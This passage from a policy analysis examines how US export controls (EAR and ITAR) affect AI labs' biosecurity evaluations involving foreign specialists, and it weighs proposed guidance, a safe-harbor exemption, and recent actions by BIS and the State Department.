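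The second part is a safe harbor, meaning a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. It would consist of a new license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organizations could then test models, and repair their safeguards, with foreign specialists without a license for each case. The suggested conditions are:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
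- The organization has biosecurity protocols and screens its staff.
- It keeps its evaluation records for the government to review.
- It undergoes periodic audits.

Issuing the guidance would take less time and money than making a new rule, and much of it only requires the agencies to explain what the regulations already mean. A guaranteed response time would be a larger commitment, because it would move AI labs ahead of other applicants unless the agencies hired more reviewers.

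The safe harbor would expand access much more under the ITAR than under the EAR. If the low-risk countries were roughly the members of the Australia Group, their nationals could already see most pathogen technology without a license, so the EAR exception would mainly add toxins such as ricin. The ITAR exemption would cover material that no current exemption for allies covers. It would therefore help evaluators more than the EAR exception, but a mistake in it would also do more harm.

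Bloomfield and colleagues also want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, since labs usually run them alongside the biological ones. A joint rule from BIS and DDTC could cover the chemical tests, but it could not authorize anyone to share Restricted Data about nuclear weapons, so the Department of Energy would have to take part.

### Whether the case for reform holds up

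An exemption for evaluators would apply to unusually dangerous files, because testers try to obtain the most harmful answer a model can give and specialists then mark which parts are correct. To exploit the exemption, a foreign intelligence service could try to place someone in an approved organization, and a company could describe almost any purchase of technical information as an evaluation.

The proposed conditions answer this only in part. Audits and retained records help the government find out what went wrong, but they cannot undo the release of a working protocol. Screening and access limits would do more to prevent one. A stricter version might let foreign specialists read the most sensitive passages only on the lab's own computers, with no copies. It could also have CAISI, which already tests models and belongs to the same department as BIS, decide which organizations qualify. OpenAI's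 submission asks for CAISI to become the government's "front door" for AI companies, which suggests that at least some of the industry would accept the choice.

There is little public evidence that licensing has delayed tests. Lehane complains of a lengthy process but does not identify an application, a waiting time or a test that OpenAI abandoned. Bloomfield and colleagues cite Lehane's submission as a sign that the obstacles are real, and otherwise reason from the rules and typical processing times. OpenAI would benefit from lighter regulation, and two of the article's three authors work for an institute that advocates changes to these rules.

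The problem may still be real. A lab that leaves a Canadian expert off its team to avoid licensing files no application, so the loss doesn't appear in licensing statistics. Companies also have good reason not to disclose that they may have controlled information on their servers. BIS and DDTC could improve the evidence by publishing how many evaluation-related applications they receive and how long each takes. Until they do, the case for guidance is much stronger than the case for a broad exemption, because guidance would be useful even if delays turned out to be rare.

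Liability can also encourage testing. If a public chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for an export, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will output. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point and want to preserve the incentive. Their safe harbor would cover evaluations and the repair of safeguards, while leaving developers responsible for what they release. OpenAI's phrase "AI safety work" is looser, and a company might stretch it to cover monitoring a model already on sale.

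Export control rules can also discourage testing. A lab that tests thoroughly creates a record that its model produces controlled information, which prosecutors could use to show that a later release was willful. A lab can avoid creating this record by not testing, although willful blindness is a poor defense. A safe harbor could reduce this problem by limiting how the government may use test results against a company that reported them promptly and fixed the fault, but neither proposal includes such a limit.

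Some people doubt the controls protect anything if foreign models can supply the same answers. Just Security notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot operate without comparable export restrictions. The EAR allow BIS to relax a control when foreign sources offer a comparable item. But BIS makes that decision for specific items, and the procedure was not designed for models that can write about thousands of them.

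The argument that the information is already available abroad is persuasive for raw transcripts that a freely available Chinese model could match. It is weaker for answer keys and graders' notes, because users of a foreign model do not learn which of its answers an expert has checked. And if the information is freely available abroad, the logical response is to stop controlling it for everyone, rather than to give evaluators the special treatment the reformers want.

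### The agencies' response so far

Neither BIS nor DDTC had publicly answered these requests by early December 2026. OpenAI's submission was one of 793 comments on a request for information. According to the Federal Register notice, the science office would not reply to individual submissions, so its silence does not indicate its opinion. BIS issued a major AI rule in November 2026, but the rule covers chips and remote computing power and does not create an exception for evaluations.

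The State Department has been more active, though mostly on other matters. In September 2026, it issued two ITAR rules that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, concern uncrewed underwater vehicles and the provisions on countries subject to a policy of denial. On November 17, it announced the results of a 90-day reform effort with 12 regulatory actions. IANS reports that State wants to cut its decision time from 60 days to 50 and to presume approval for certain applications without administrative defects. State would not automatically approve an application when the 50 days ran out.

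Ten days is a modest gain for an evaluation that lasts a few weeks. The presumption of approval could matter more if it covered technical data for safety testing, but the State Department has not said that it will.

On October 1, State published a proposal to remove some items from the USML and revise several definitions. Comments closed on November 30. The removed items would move to the EAR, which would help evaluators if any of them were in Category XIV. The proposal's new exemption would not help evaluators, because it covers the temporary return of a foreign defense article to its foreign manufacturer.

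The reform that sounds most like OpenAI's request is a planned ITAR "general license", which would approve certain transfers in advance. *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reported on December 3 that State was still considering how to formalize it. The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) quoted Fleet White, the official in Brunnstrom's report, as expecting it to begin in earnest in January 2027. The license is meant for trusted partner governments and for routinely traded items of low sensitivity, chiefly in shipbuilding. The U.K. AI Security Institute belongs to a government that might qualify, but instructions for a modified pathogen are among the USML items least like the routine, low-sensitivity ones the license is meant for.
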